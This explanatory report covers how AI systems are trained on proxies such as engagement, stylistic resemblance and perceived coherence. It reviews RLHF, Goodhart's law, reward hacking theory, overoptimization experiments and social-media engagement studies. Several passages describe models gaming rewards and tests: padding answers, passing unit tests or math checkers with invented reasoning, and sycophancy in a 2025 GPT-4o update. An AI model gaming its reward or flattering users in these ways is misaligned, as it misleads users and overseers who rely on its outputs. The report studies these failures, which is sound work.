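# Engagement, style and perceived coherence as proxies that AI systems learn to exploit

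## How a quality without a formula becomes a training signal

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which needs a signal, a number for each answer that training then increases. Some tasks make this number easy to produce, since a computer can check whether a sum is right. But nobody has a formula for good advice, a clear explanation or a tactful letter, so developers use things they can observe. They record whether people keep using the system, compare its output with examples they think are good, or ask a reader whether an answer seems coherent.

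Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training chatbots, that developers can't write down what people want from an answer, so they have to use people's choices between answers as a substitute. A score based on those choices can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. *Over Optimization*, another chapter of the same book, gives the example of a long, confident answer that scores well but helps no more than a plainer one.

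### From predicted text to a released product

A language model is first trained only to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. If it is given an exam question, it may well write another question instead of an answer, because exam questions usually appear in lists.

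*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known form of the standard remedy. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. This fine-tuning still trained the model to predict the next word, but now in good answers to people's requests. Next, the contractors ranked the model's own outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers the contractors would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model, rather than a person, scored the answers, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

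The contractors preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that the model now fitted the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, which is much narrower than fitting "human values".

Later systems follow the same general procedure but may get the example answers and the reward from different sources. Lambert says in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook that the example answers now come mostly from other language models. The reward may come from an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), engineers at the Chinese company DeepSeek explain that they use rules and test cases wherever a program can check the answer. For everything else, they have dropped the separate reward model and train a single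 network both to write answers and to grade them using written criteria.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluates a candidate ChatGPT model after training. Staff run the model through test sets and safety checks, and experts spend time talking to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". The company then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. After that, people decide whether to release it.

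An A/B test helps determine which version of a model the public gets, though it doesn't adjust the network itself. OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Over a series of such choices, the released versions will tend to have whatever qualities the tests favoured. Optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection favours whatever raises a proxy, therefore builds up through release decisions as well as through training.

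### Turning comparisons into a reward

Raters say "A is better than B". Reinforcement learning needs a score for A alone. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. Each competitor has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If we write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

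$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Picking B therefore causes a larger adjustment, which raises B's score relative to A's. After many thousands of these adjustments, the network can score answers that no human has seen.

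The formula rests on assumptions about people, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: every answer has one fixed true value, each rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. When two raters want different things, the formula therefore treats their disagreement as bias in judging the same value. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limit. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course adds that preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and have many dimensions "squashed into one number".

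Scarce data may matter more than any of this. Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots, so each model appears in over 26,000 comparisons on average. An answer in a reward model's training set is typically compared with only one other answer, once. That is too little to estimate the answer's strength, so the reward model has to predict its score from features of the text. It can use any feature that tended to accompany winning answers, whether or not that feature had anything to do with why they deserved to win.

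Sun and colleagues still partly defend Bradley-Terry training. Picking good answers requires only the right order, not the true values, and they show that Bradley-Terry training aims at the right order, as do simpler classifiers. Problems arise where the order is wrong.

### Goodhart's law, and some definitions

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came two decades later.

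In that slogan, the "target" is the number people chase. In this report, the target is what designers or users actually want from a system, and the proxy is the observable stand-in they use to train, rank or select systems. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the target as *r*\* and the proxy as *r̃*, and calls a reward misspecified when the proxy does not rank answers in the same order as the target.

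*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a measure as a proxy only if it correlates with the target under some ordinary baseline of behaviour. Its example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The designer wants shorter commutes and rewards average speed, which is sensible because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when humans drive in their usual way. However, the correlation may not hold for driving that nobody had imagined.

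Reward hacking ordinarily means raising the reward through behaviour that doesn't serve the target. Laidlaw and colleagues use the term only when optimizing the proxy leaves the target worse off than the baseline did, because without such a threshold any mediocre result might count. The looser sense is more useful for chatbots, where padding an answer can earn reward without making the answer much worse. Cases where raising the proxy eventually lowers the target need a separate name, proxy failure, and have their own conditions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) found in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost any proxy can be raised in a way that lowers the target.

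Exploiting a proxy differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. In overfitting, as Lambert explains, the measure is fine but the model has memorized the training data. A model that exploits a proxy gets better at what the proxy measures, even on new examples, but the proxy is the wrong measure.

### What the number stands for

Engagement, style and coherence can be scored numerically, at least for training. As Wang and colleagues point out, human comparisons, the verdicts of AI judges and the results of automatic checks all reduce to an evaluator that takes in an answer and gives out one number. That number can stand for either a rule that someone wrote down or a quality that nobody defined.

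Anyone can read a written rule and work out which cases its author forgot, but when a quality has no definition, they can examine only people's reactions and a network fitted to them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) similarly describes reward models built from preferences as applicable almost anywhere but potentially opaque, and checkable rewards as reliable but limited to outcomes that a program can check.

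Much current work sits between the two and uses rubrics, lists of written criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call such tasks "semi-verifiable" and give the arithmetic. Each criterion *j* has a weight *w*, positive for things a good answer does and negative for things it should avoid, and the judge returns a verdict *V* of 1 (met) or 0 (not met):

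$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

A rubric for a medical question might add 5 points if the answer urges the patient to seek emergency care, add 3 if it asks how long the symptoms have lasted, and subtract 4 if it states a diagnosis with unwarranted certainty. An answer that does all three earns (5 + 3 − 4) / 8, or 0.5. The weights are explicit, so anyone can dispute them, but whether certainty is "unwarranted" is a matter of judgment, so the undefined quality remains in the grader's verdicts. Shan and Shao (2026) make the related point in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubrics are written in ordinary language and share its ambiguity.

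Where nobody has defined the quality, the number can still come from three quite different kinds of evidence.

Engagement is a record of behaviour, such as clicks, time spent, conversation length and return visits, so nobody has to judge any particular answer. Lambert adds smaller actions that a company could log, like asking for the answer again or closing the tab.

Stylistic resemblance is likeness in wording, form and tone to examples that someone considers good. Fine-tuning rewards it directly, because the penalty grows as the model assigns lower probability to the words of the example answer. It rewards truth only to the extent that the examples are true. Some developers use resemblance deliberately. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the team behind the Chinese model of that name uses answers by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors", after noticing that models which learn only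 from model-written text converge on a recognizable manner, often "verbose, formulaic".

Perceived coherence is an observer's impression that an answer is fluent, consistent and makes sense. It is seldom scored separately. More often it influences which of two answers a rater chooses, or whether an AI judge marks a criterion as met. The observer can see whether the sentences fit together, but checking them against the facts often takes work that the observer hasn't done.

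### Selection that nobody writes down as a score

Training signals are numbers, but a system can also come under pressure that no one has recorded as a number. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an example from reinforcement learning, where the model writes many answers on machines that may fail or be needed for more urgent work. The paper warns that discarding an interrupted answer and starting it again is "mathematically incorrect", because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption and restarting therefore favors them.

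Suppose the chance of an interruption is 10% in any minute, and the model is equally inclined to write a one-minute answer or a ten-minute one. The short answer finishes without interruption 90% of the time, and the long one about 35%. If the model starts again from nothing after every interruption, roughly 72% of the finished answers will be short. The training data then favour short answers, even though no reward is based on length. The engineers avoid this by saving each word-piece as the model produces it and resuming from there.

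Users who leave can have a similar effect. If a company logs departures and trains its model to reduce them, departures become an engagement signal. Even if the company doesn't log them, people who disliked the product have left, and the next A/B test draws on those who stayed. Those users may answer sincerely, but the earlier product helped select them. It is hard to say how strong this effect is for chatbots because the users who left are no longer there to ask.

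The reuse of model outputs is easier to document. OpenAI says it fine-tunes on ideal answers "written by humans or existing models", and Lambert describes the common procedure, in which developers take some good prompts, have a strong model write variations on them, have the same model or another one answer them all, and filter the results. The next model learns to treat any habits of phrasing that get past the filter as part of a good answer, though probably nobody chose them.

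### Hard cases

Approval, a user's explicit verdict on an answer, should be kept separate from engagement, even though companies often log a thumbs-up alongside clicks and time spent. A thumbs-up is closer to an impression, because the user has read the answer and judged it, which time spent doesn't show. It is unclear from the rating whether the user liked the answer's accuracy, agreed with it or enjoyed its tone, and probably only some users give one. OpenAI used these ratings as a training reward in its ill-fated GPT-4o update of April 2025.

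The unit test, at the other end, is a written rule, a small program that checks whether a piece of code returns the right result. Passing it is still only a proxy for working software, because the tests cover the cases somebody thought of. Wang and colleagues make the same point about automatic checkers in mathematics, which reward a correct final answer regardless of how the model reached it, so a guess with invented reasoning can receive the same reward as a real derivation. Models can game tests just as they can game impressions, but an engineer can then open the test file and find the missing requirement, which isn't possible for "helpful" because no such file defines it.

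Before that same April release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their impression was never turned into a score, so it could affect only the decision to release, and OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and favourable A/B numbers. Lambert later expressed some sympathy for the company in the newsletter Interconnects, noting that odd models are common, that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a launch, and that "relying on qualitative judgments feels risky". OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the A/B tests look good.

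An essay grade is the hardest to classify because it can combine all of these. The marking scheme is a written rule. The sample essays that show markers what a top grade looks like bring in resemblance. Deciding whether an argument "develops clearly" takes an impression, from a tired teacher or an AI judge. When a grade goes up, it matters which part raised it, and accuracy figures for the grader may not settle that. Plesner and colleagues trained language models on rubric verdicts from a range of AI judges, then had three stronger models score the results. GPT oss 20B agreed with those reference models better than Grok 4.20 did, yet on one set of medical questions the model trained on GPT oss 20B's verdicts scored 0.37, against 0.46 for the model trained on Grok's. Very weak judges did do harm, so agreement matters to some extent. But models trained on verdicts from Qwen3 8B, a judge with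 respectable agreement, ended up scoring lower than before training, and the experiments don't show why. This happened even when Qwen3 8B was trained on its own verdicts.

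## When maximizing a proxy makes things worse

A measure can be a good stand-in for what people want and still do harm when training pushes it far enough. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically how this happens, and *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, replaces a weak part of that model. The argument is that maximizing a proxy is bad because it drives everything outside the proxy to the lowest possible level. It is a theorem that maximizing the proxy has this effect, but the claim that the effect is bad needs more defence, because the result is sometimes an improvement.

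### What happens to the qualities left out

The model describes the state of the world, or a single answer, as a list of features, each with a numerical value that can't fall below a set minimum. The target can depend on all the features, while the proxy increases with some and is unaffected by the rest. Every feature also uses limited resources, so at some point having more of one means having less of another.

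Under these assumptions, if optimization settles at the proxy's maximum, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free up some of the budget without changing the proxy. Using that budget on a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Neth's worked example uses happiness and beauty, but the numbers serve equally well for the polish *x* and accuracy *y* of a chatbot's answer. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below 0, and the limit is

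$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

so each extra point of polish costs twice as much as the one before. The best affordable answer has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose nobody can measure accuracy, and training maximizes polish alone. Accuracy ends at 0 and polish at about 4.25, where 2^*x* reaches 19.

Whether that is a loss depends on where training started. The theorem doesn't assume a particular route, but the table shows a natural one, in which polish increases without reducing accuracy until the budget runs out.

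| Start (polish, accuracy) | Value at the start | Highest value on the way | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25 |

Both routes improve the answer at first. The route from (3, 3) makes the answer worse than it started once polish passes 4. The route from (2, 2) also loses value after its peak, but its final answer is still slightly better than its first.

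The theorem depends on the cost limit. For a chatbot, this limit might represent the length of an answer or how much a model of a given size can learn. How far polish and accuracy compete is an empirical question. If they didn't compete at all, lowering accuracy would free up nothing for polish, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### When that outcome is bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of value, the feasible states at least that good, ignoring the floors, must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. They prove that when this condition holds, maximizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that some feature missing from the proxy has a low enough floor.

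One of Neth's two objections is that the condition is too weak, because the proviso about floors may not hold. The polish example satisfies Compactness, yet training from (2, 2) ends with a higher total than it started with, because accuracy can't go below 0. If accuracy could fall to −10, polish would end at about 4.32 and the total at about −5.7.

Compactness is also too strong a condition, since it excludes any target with a worst possible value. Suppose we convert *x* + *y* into a score between 0 and 1 that ranks all answers as before. Every feasible state now scores at least 0, even one with an accuracy of minus a million, so the set of feasible states scoring at least 0 is unbounded and Compactness fails. But maximizing polish still sacrifices accuracy.

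Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one missing feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then can't give the best result. The condition would fail if the limit were *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the true value *x* + 2*y*. The best answer would be (0, 5), with no polish, because each unit of polish would displace a unit of accuracy worth twice as much. Training on accuracy alone would find that answer, even though the proxy omits polish.

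Actual Balance holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. In this example, it holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), and the dividing line is a starting value of 4.25. When Actual Balance holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing. The condition only requires ranking states from worse to better, so it can be used for target qualities that have no formula.

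So a proxy is most useful when the starting point is poor. The original GPT-3 had so much room for improvement that even a crude reward could help, but the same reward might harm a chatbot that is already good. Neth also compares the loss from using a proxy with the effort of finding out what the target is. Maximizing polish gives an answer about 2.4 worse than the best possible one, so if the effort of measuring accuracy would outweigh that loss, maximizing polish is still the better choice. Stopping partway would be better still. The theorem covers only where optimization ends up, not how soon the decline begins.

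### What kind of proxy engagement is

Polish in this example is a subset proxy, which includes only part of what people want. A simplified proxy includes everything but combines it wrongly, for instance by weighting all features equally because nobody knows the right weights. If accuracy mattered three times as much as polish, the best achievable answer would be worth about 14.0, and maximizing the plain sum would give one worth about 13.3. The loss is fairly small, and the theorem about missing features doesn't apply.

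Laidlaw and colleagues study correlated proxies, which measure something people may not want for its own sake but that tends to accompany what they do want. The theorem also covers these proxies, because its proof only requires a proxy to increase with the features it measures. However, the losses are worse. If only accuracy counts and polish is just a sign of it, maximizing polish reduces the value to 0 from any starting point, including (2, 2), which was safe before.

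Engagement is mostly a correlated proxy for the user's benefit, since few people value time with a chatbot for its own sake. For the company it can be a subset proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender system whose designer wants ad revenue (measured by clicks or watch time), meaningful interactions, varied content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. If none can fall below 0, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes the sum of revenue and interactions ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, maximizing any pair of features eventually led to a loss of true value.

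Resemblance to good examples is a correlated proxy for competence, because an answer can have the form of an expert's answer without the substance. In a tactful letter, though, the tone is part of what the user asked for. An impression of coherence is closest to a subset proxy, because readers want clarity and consistency, but the impression doesn't cover whatever they couldn't check. It is also partly a simplified proxy, because it combines everything the reader noticed into one judgment, with weights that nobody chose.

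### Four ways a correlation fails

Neth's version of the model has no uncertainty, and its polish score measures polish exactly. Real scores also contain errors. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a proxy and a goal can break down.

The regressional kind is the mildest. Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the most flattering errors, as when a basketball team picks its players by height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019). Suppose quality and error are independent, both average 0, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The expected quality of an answer that scores 4 is then

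$$4 \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}} = 4 \times \frac{1}{2} = 2$$

An answer that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so it is still right to choose it. Errors like these make results disappointing but never make further selection harmful. This lends some support to the complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the regressional case doesn't feel like what Goodhart's original law was about. But selection is only guaranteed to be harmless here because of the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, huge errors are more common than huge merits, and among the very top scores a higher score goes with lower quality.

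In the extremal kind, optimization goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and training then produces answers far longer than any in the data. The causal kind can also produce overly long answers, because informative answers tend to be long but adding words doesn't make an answer informative.

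The adversarial kind involves someone else with their own goals. The standard story, which may not be true, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

### Almost any proxy can go wrong

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the target. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the target gives 1 point for each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room.

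That reward also fails once the robot can choose its actions by probability. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. It earns 0.9, and its work is worth 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, it earns 1, but its work is worth only 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can use any mix of probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all behaviour exactly as the target does and those that score all behaviour the same. Considering only behaviour that scores close to the maximum doesn't help. This case applies to chatbots because language models choose their words by probability.

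This standard is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some possible behaviour neglects the dishes and solves climate change, even though a robot that never finds that behaviour is not a concern. A hackable proxy may also never cause harm in practice, and finding out how often one does requires experiments.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements at OpenAI in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 family. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against these proxies. They did this with reinforcement learning and with a simpler method, best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with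 the highest proxy score.

With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell as the proxy score continued to climb. Let *d* stand for how far the optimized model has moved from the original (technically, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

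where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The peak comes at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets. The decline was gentler with larger reward models. A larger language model started from a better place but overoptimized about as much, though the team tried only two sizes.

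Normally distributed regressional errors can't explain a falling gold score, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the extremal mechanism. Because the gold standard is itself a reward model, their experiment can't measure any gap between what raters choose and what they want.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model as the target and a small one as the proxy, and found the same pattern. Unrestrained training lowered the target score from 16.4 to 9.2, while training with a penalty for straying from the original model raised it to between 16.8 and 16.9. In their traffic simulator, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving and left the cars on the ramps standing still.

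Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on the mix of proxies tested, which ranged from near copies of the true reward to unrelated rewards, so it isn't an estimate for chatbots.

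In their geometric explanation, the proxy and the target are two arrows, each pointing in the direction of fastest improvement. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy's arrow also improves the target. Eventually the system reaches a limit on what it can do and has to turn and follow that boundary, which may lead away from the target. The polish example follows this pattern. When training starts from (3, 3), the turn comes at 3.58, where the budget runs out.

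### Changing the proxy, or stopping early

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as circumstances change. They define a feature's sensitivity as the value it adds for each extra unit of resources it uses. At (4, 2), a little more accuracy takes a quarter of the resources that the same amount of polish does, so a designer who knew this would start rewarding accuracy. They prove that the process converges to the best possible state if the designer always builds the proxy from the most and least sensitive features and the system keeps all the others fixed.

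Neth finds the assumptions too strong. The designer would have to know how sensitive every feature is at every stage, which means measuring the target, and people use proxies because they can't do that. The system would have to hold constant features that nobody can measure. The proof also relies on Compactness. Neth accepts that changing the proxy sometimes works and that using several at once can help, but even several proxies can miss a quality that nobody knows how to measure.

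Stopping early requires less knowledge, because the designer needs only a sense of whether the true value is going up or down. In what Neth calls "chill optimization", the designer maximizes the best proxy available, stops when things start getting worse, and looks for a better one. This doesn't guarantee the best result, but it does well in the polish example, where stopping at the peak gives 6.58 from (3, 3), close to the best possible 6.64, and 6 from (2, 2).

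Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the target. The designer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the target. Training stops when the proxy is rising so slowly, relative to how much behaviour is changing, that some target within that angle would start to fall. The rule prevented every drop in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer sets the limit too low, the rule may give no protection. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving away from the original model, which is a rougher version of the same idea. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early.

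Neth thinks stopping early is plausible for both public policy and AI, but it is hard to know when to stop. The harm may show up late, or a decline may have some other cause. A user misled by a polished answer might not find out for months, and by then the company may have released another version of the system.

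## Engagement as evidence of what people value

A company that wants to stop optimizing before it does harm needs some way to tell whether its users are still benefiting. Most companies have data on what users do, which costs almost nothing to record. Social media companies were ranking posts by predicted engagement well before anyone tuned a chatbot for retention, so most of the evidence on whether engagement reflects what users value comes from social media feeds.

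### What the measures record

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. It distinguishes actions on a single item, such as a click or the time spent watching a video, from retention, the choice to use the platform at all.

A click shows that a headline or thumbnail worked, but the user clicks before seeing the item itself. Time spent is measured after the user has seen the item, but a minute counts the same whether the user was fascinated or irritated. Session length covers the whole visit, including anything the user consumed after they had meant to leave. Return visits are closest to a considered decision, but people also return out of habit or because their friends are there.

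In 2012 YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term.

Most feeds combine several measures. The system estimates the chance that a particular user will click on a post, like it, reply to it and so on, multiplies each chance by a weight, and adds up the results. Platforms would like to choose the weights that maximize long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them.

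### The argument from revealed preference

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Applied to a feed, the argument is that people choose what they value and engagement records their choices, so more engagement means more value. The argument is appealing partly because it lets users, rather than designers, decide what is good for them.

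But people don't always choose what they value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest would rather have it moved out of reach. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

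Engagement is also a poor record of choices. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to posts that anger them and click on things to find out what they are. Some Twitter users "favorited" a tweet just to bookmark it or to end a conversation. After Twitter began playing videos automatically, a view was presumably weaker evidence that someone had chosen to watch.

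Even if every click were a sincere choice, more clicks wouldn't necessarily mean more value. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of instructional videos, each a sensible choice at the time, when one short video would have been enough.

### How a session can get longer and worse

Kleinberg and colleagues model the potato chip example mathematically. In their model, the platform is designed only to make its users happy but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from mistaken inference rather than the pursuit of profit.

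A user looks at one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to impulse, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise the user considers whether to continue, and leaves if they have had enough. After each item, they still want more with probability *q*. While they do, an item is worth *v* to them on average, but looking at it means giving up something else worth *W*. Once they have had enough, further items are worth nothing to them, and they still give up *W* for each one they look at.

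A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Adding up the two parts gives

$$\text{length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The considered side of the user also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if the expected net value is negative.

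Suppose *W* is 1. The table starts from an ordinary feed and changes it in three ways.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

All three changes lengthen the session from two items to five. One makes the user much better off and the other two make them worse off, but the platform can't tell from session length which one helped. The padded feed resembles the instructional videos and doesn't depend on impulse.

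If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions continue to lengthen until *p* reaches 0.8, when they last six items and are worth nothing to the user. If *p* rises any further, the user quits and engagement drops to zero. Someone tracking only session length would see steady improvement and then an unexplained departure.

A stronger pull on impulse isn't always bad, because enjoyable things can be hard to put down. Suppose that in the ordinary feed *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 3 + 2*p*. Net value then rises from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero at about 0.88. Over the same range the session grows from two items to three and then to about nine and a half, so its length fails as a proxy for net value.

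Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either appeal more strongly to impulse, or hold their interest longer while being worth less per item. They also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly optimal when no content appeals strongly to impulse and all of it is about equally valuable.

A platform can test whether engagement reflects what people value by asking them how worthwhile a session was and checking whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. It can also count how many people visit, since long sessions among a shrinking group of users are a bad sign. Average session length among current users doesn't show this decline because it excludes people who have quit.

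The model assumes that the considered side's preferences are the user's real ones. Not everyone will accept this, because impulsive enjoyment is still enjoyment. The model also assumes that users know how good a typical visit will be and never form habits. It shows that engagement and value can diverge, but finding out whether they do on a real platform requires asking people.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

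For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, having preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, and the team also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

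The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile.

| Rating | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
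| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic timeline. Yet people liked its tweets only slightly more overall than those in the chronological timeline, and they liked its political tweets less. Under the revealed-preference argument, they should have valued the algorithm's tweets clearly more. Readers also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the algorithm's tweets. The team had expected more happiness but less of the other three, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring users back.

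The result is evidence against engagement as a measure of what people value, but mainly for political content. The data comes from a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. They also rated twenty tweets in a row, whereas people using Twitter normally scroll past most tweets.

Ranking by what people say they want may show them more of what they already believe. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person had most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the team used hostility to break ties between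 equally wanted tweets, the timeline became much less hostile without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. These results come from a pool of about twenty tweets per person, half of them chosen for engagement, and a platform would have far more to choose from.

Answers also depend on the question. Several participants in the workshop on ranking had found large differences between people's answers when asked whether they like a post and when asked whether it is "good for the world". A stated preference is still a proxy, though it is closer to a considered judgment than a click is.

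### Treating value as a hidden variable

Psychologists can't observe depression directly, so they infer it from many imperfect signs. Milli, Belli and Hardt propose treating value the same way. They assume that each item either has value to a user or doesn't, and that nobody can observe which. The system then ranks items by the probability that they have value, given everything the user did.

To estimate that probability, the designer needs an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning is fairly certain. On Twitter, the researchers used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

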